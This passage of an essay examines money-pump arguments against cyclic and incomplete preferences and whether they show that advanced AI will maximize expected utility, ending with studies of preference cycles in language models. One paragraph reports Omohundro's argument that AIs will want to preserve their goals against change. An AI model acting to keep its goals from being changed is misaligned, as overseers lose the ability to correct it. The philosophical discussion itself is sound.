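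The argument depends on her ranking G1 above G2. Gustafsson supports this ranking with a dominance principle that compares equally likely results. G1 gives her a one-in-three chance each of A, B and C. G2 gives her the same chances of A, B and C, but with two payments taken off each. Each result of G2 is a worse version of an equally likely result of G1, so she should prefer G1.

Comparing the gambles event by event gives the opposite ranking. She prefers C−− to A, A−− to B, and B−− to C, so she prefers G2's outcome whichever event occurs. Gustafsson acknowledges this in a note and uses it as another argument against her. If she accepts both ways of comparing gambles, she must prefer G1 to G2 and also G2 to G1, so her original preferences are incompatible with the two principles together.

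A defender of cyclic preferences can escape the pump by giving up the matching principle and comparing the gambles event by event. The agent then prefers G2 to G1, and G1 to G1−. She refuses the first trade, expects to end up with G2, and is content with it. Backward induction would lead her to the same choice, so her ranking of the gambles protects her without self-regulation.

If she escapes this way, an exploiter could still offer her G2 for G1 in a single choice, and she would accept, making two payments to end up with the same chances of A, B and C. She could give Ahmed's reply to Cantwell, that whichever event occurs, the exploiter must give up something she prefers to what she had. But she would also have to care about which event brings which result. Suppose a fourth gamble gave A−− in event 1, B−− in event 2 and C−− in event 3. It offers the same chances as G2, but comparing event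 by event, she ranks it below G1 and G2 above G1. Such differences don't matter in expected utility theory, and she would need some reason to think they do.

The pump has another gap even if we accept the matching principle. Under the uncovered-choice rule, G1 excludes G2 only if she prefers G1 both to G2 and to everything she ranks below G2. She could refuse G1− and then plan to trade in only one or two of the three events, which adds six gambles to the set. The preferences that Gustafsson derives don't determine how G1 compares with these. If she ranked one of them below G2 but didn't prefer G1 to it, and nothing else excluded G2, refusing would be safe. Self-regulation would then forbid her to pay for G1− as long as G1− remained unacceptable.

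Kosonen considers a narrower rule that might seem better suited to such cases. It requires an agent to avoid, where possible, any option that may lead her to pay for a plan she could keep for free. In Gustafsson's pump, the rule counts against G1−. Whether it also counts against G2 again depends on whether one looks at the chances or at each event, since G2 is a more expensive version of G1 only if one looks at the chances.

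Kosonen rejects the narrower rule because it can make an agent overpay. In her example, an agent can buy a lottery ticket for one fee, or pay double to get it without a later offer to swap. The agent foresees that if she bought the cheaper ticket, she would accept the swap and end up with a prospect she now likes less than what she started with, so she pays double. The rule allows this because she didn't own the ticket to begin with.

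### From exploitation to irrationality

Even a money pump that works needs further premises to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and Gustafsson states two. One is the Principle of Unexploitability, which applies to an agent who knows what decision problem she faces. Suppose she can keep something by refusing all of an exploiter's offers, and she prefers it to the same thing with a cost attached. According to the principle, it is then irrational for her to follow a plan that gets her the version with the cost.

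Gustafsson uses the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to move from that single situation to the agent's preferences in general. Under this principle, if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality forbids that combination in every situation. He thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, so it doesn't matter that the agent may never meet an exploiter, or that, as Derek Parfit objected, cyclic preferences sometimes have good effects. Rabinowicz questions this part of the argument when he doubts that exploitability shows irrationality.

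Self-regulation bears on whether cyclic preferences force an agent to be irrational. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with such preferences can pay, which violates Unexploitability, or refuse, which violates backward induction. Gustafsson counts backward induction as a requirement of rationality at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice, so on his view her preferences leave her no rational option. If Ahmed is right that she may compare A− with everything she could still reach, refusing violates no requirement of rationality, and her preferences don't force her to be irrational.

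## What the dispute means for the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Some writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their coherence argument is that agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory can be exploited, so capable agents will come to conform to the theory. If the argument works, we can know something about a future system without knowing its goals or how its makers built it.

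### The argument in steps

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version in a short conference talk in 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility is open to exploitation, which means losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.
2. A self-improving AI will examine its own design for every possible vulnerability, and it will have an incentive to remove them all if that isn't too expensive.
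3. In the limit, it will therefore behave like the rational agent of economic theory, who maximizes expected utility.

Cyclic preferences are Omohundro's simplest example of a vulnerability. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving her situation by her own standards. He thinks markets and evolution also push agents toward rationality, but only where competitors are already exploiting a weakness. He expects an AI that can inspect itself to also consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

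The prediction need not rely on self-improvement. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, optimization strong and general enough to remove obviously wasteful behaviour should also remove the violations of coherence that humans could predict. This conclusion is about how the agent looks to us. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that if a powerful machine still goes in circles in some subtle way, we won't be able to see it.

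### Changing the rule instead of the preferences

Yudkowsky's main example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, so he ends up with mushroom again and has lost a penny.

Like the Standard Money Pump, this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the diner knows which swaps are coming, he sees that accepting the onion slice will lead him back to mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he keeps the pineapple, and he has paid a penny for something he wanted.

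Yudkowsky's example for the Independence axiom has the same weakness. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that decides whether such a person gets to play, and a switch that selects either the guaranteed million or the gamble. She pays a penny before the toss to select the gamble, and if she wins the toss, she pays another penny to switch back to the guaranteed million. If she had foreseen the second payment, she would have left the switch alone.

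An advanced AI could presumably look ahead, so the coherence argument needs money pumps that work on agents with foresight, such as the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson offers such pumps for three of the four axioms from which he derives expected utility theory. For the fourth, Continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

Ahmed's rule bears on the step from being exploitable to changing one's preferences. Omohundro spoke nine years before Ahmed's paper appeared, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss it, so what follows applies the rule to their argument. An AI that discovered it had exploitable cyclic preferences could revise them, but it could also keep them and change how it chooses over a series of offers. A self-regulating agent keeps both its money and its cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump, so it would find no costly behaviour to correct in this case.

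Omohundro himself gives a reason an AI might choose to change its rule. He argues that AIs will want to preserve their goals, because a system that changes its goals may act badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its future. He is discussing systems that already have a utility function, but the point seems to extend to cyclic preferences. If an agent breaks its cycle by coming to prefer A to C, its later self will pay to swap C for A, even though the agent now prefers C to A.

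Agents with cyclic preferences also have a good reason to revise them. An agent that ranks A, B and C by fixed utilities and accepts only trades that raise its utility can never end up with its original option and less money, even if it has no foresight. A self-regulator has to know what offers are coming and work out where each might lead. Even then, it may still pay in the Self-Regulation Money Pump, and nobody has shown that the rule protects agents who violate Independence. If an AI had to find a separate remedy for each weakness, adopting consistent preferences might be easier.

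### A norm of rationality and a prediction

Even a money pump that defeats self-regulation wouldn't show what AI systems will be like. Gustafsson's argument concerns rationality, and he says explicitly that it isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. To predict how AI systems will behave, we need to know how often they will face money pumps, how much they will lose, and what it would take to prevent the loss.

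The distinction also gives more weight to Ahmed's reply that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. According to the coherence argument, AI systems will change because exploitation causes them losses. If a system avoids those losses, being judged irrational by philosophers gives it no incentive to change.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, makes a related objection. The expected utility theorem implies that agents who violate it will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances, but it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. Real agents can also only approximate that ideal.

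A weaker version of the prediction survives this criticism. Rohin Shah had denied that coherence arguments show advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments are still relevant because they imply a force towards such behavior. This is easier to defend than the claim that goal-directed AI is inevitable, because it allows that other forces may outweigh this one. Ahmed's rule would reduce the pressure on agents to give up cyclic preferences, at least in the money pumps it blocks.

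It is also unclear what behaviour the prediction rules out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Even the diner who pays a penny to end up with the slice he started with could be maximizing utility if he valued making exactly those swaps.

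The coherence argument therefore has a definite conclusion only if it restricts what utility can depend on. If each of A, B and C must have a fixed utility wherever it occurs, a self-regulator with cyclic preferences has no utility function, yet it keeps its money in the Upfront Money Pump. If utility may also depend on which offers the agent has refused, any agent can count as a utility maximizer, including the self-regulator.

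Gustafsson's own restriction sets aside differences that a rational agent must ignore. It is less useful for predicting how an advanced AI will behave, because the AI might care about those differences anyway.

### Incomplete preferences and the role of memory

A similar dispute concerns Completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Gustafsson's example is someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. She doesn't prefer either, but she isn't indifferent between them, because she prefers the apple to the apple minus a penny yet can't rank either of these against the orange.

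Suppose she starts with the apple and can trade it for the orange, and then trade the orange for the apple minus a penny. Her preferences allow both trades, so she may end up paying a penny for the apple she already had. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, though, she doesn't prefer what she is offered in either trade.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the general claim that agents must either act like expected utility maximizers or pursue dominated strategies, which do worse than some available alternative. He and others defend incomplete preferences with a rule against choosing any option the agent likes less than one she has already turned down. She may trade her apple for the orange, but she must then refuse the apple minus a penny, because she likes it less than the apple she gave up.

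Self-regulation would also protect her. The apple minus a penny is unacceptable while the apple is still available, and trading for the orange might lead to that outcome, so she keeps the apple. She doesn't have to remember anything, but she can't take the orange, which the other rule allows.

One objection to Thornley's approach is that an agent who follows such a rule gradually starts to behave as if her preferences were complete. Once she has traded the apple for the orange, she acts as though she prefers the orange to the apple minus a penny. Defenders of the rule answer that she made the original choice arbitrarily and might choose differently if she faced the same options again. The disagreement matters in practice because one proposal for keeping AI systems easy to shut down requires that they have no preference about when they are shut down.

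Thornley's rule requires the agent to consider options that are no longer available, which decision-tree separability forbids. Some critics of money pumps think this prohibition counts against separability, because it treats agents as if they had no memory. They say a real agent could look at all the coming offers, choose an outcome and refuse any trade that would take her away from it.

An agent can satisfy separability and still remember every offer, if she thinks the past gives her no reason to choose differently now. Gustafsson argues for this view in rejecting resolute choice.

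The point about memory is stronger as an objection to the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. A designer could give an AI a record of what it has held and forbid it to buy any of it back at a loss. This would protect the AI from many money pumps, whether or not the restriction is rational.

However, an agent with cyclic preferences can't always follow Thornley's rule. Suppose an agent in the repeated-offers pump trades A for C and is then offered B. Under the rule, she must refuse, because she likes B less than A, which she gave up. When the exploiter repeats the offer, she still can't take B, but she can't keep C either, because she likes it less than the B she has just refused, so the rule forbids both of her options. The narrower ban on buying things back at a loss avoids this deadlock, because it would only stop her from taking A−.

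### Cycles in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how often the preferences of language models form cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, to allow for the effect of position, and then sampled groups of three outcomes to see how often the preferences formed a cycle. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

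For comparison, a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers to three pairwise questions are circular. The largest models are far more consistent. But 500 outcomes contain more than 20 million groups of three, so even a rate of half a percent would leave about 100,000 cycles. An exploiter needs only one, but the model must hold the preferences in it firmly enough to pay to act on them, so cycles that come from inconsistent answers about nearly equal outcomes would be of little use.

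It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do, though Mazeika and colleagues found some connection. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Other language models compared the results without knowing what had been promised.

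Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons against work done for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task when the researchers urged them to make an effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to pairwise questions aren't evidence that the preferences those answers express motivate a model in other settings.

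Even when pairwise questions reveal a cycle in a model's preferences, they don't show what the model would do if it knew that a series of offers was coming. This matters for the dispute about money pumps because two models with the same cyclic answers might follow different rules when choosing over time, and only one of them might lose money.

The Upfront Money Pump could test whether a model with a stable preference cycle pays or keeps its money, provided the model is given a full description of the offers. A model that reasons by backward induction would pay at once and end up with A−. A self-regulating model would refuse to pay and then take B, while one that treated each offer as the last would wait for C. A model that refused all three offers and kept A would be sticking to a plan against its preference at the final node. The test wouldn't show conclusively how a model chooses, since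 a resolute model might also have planned to take B or C.
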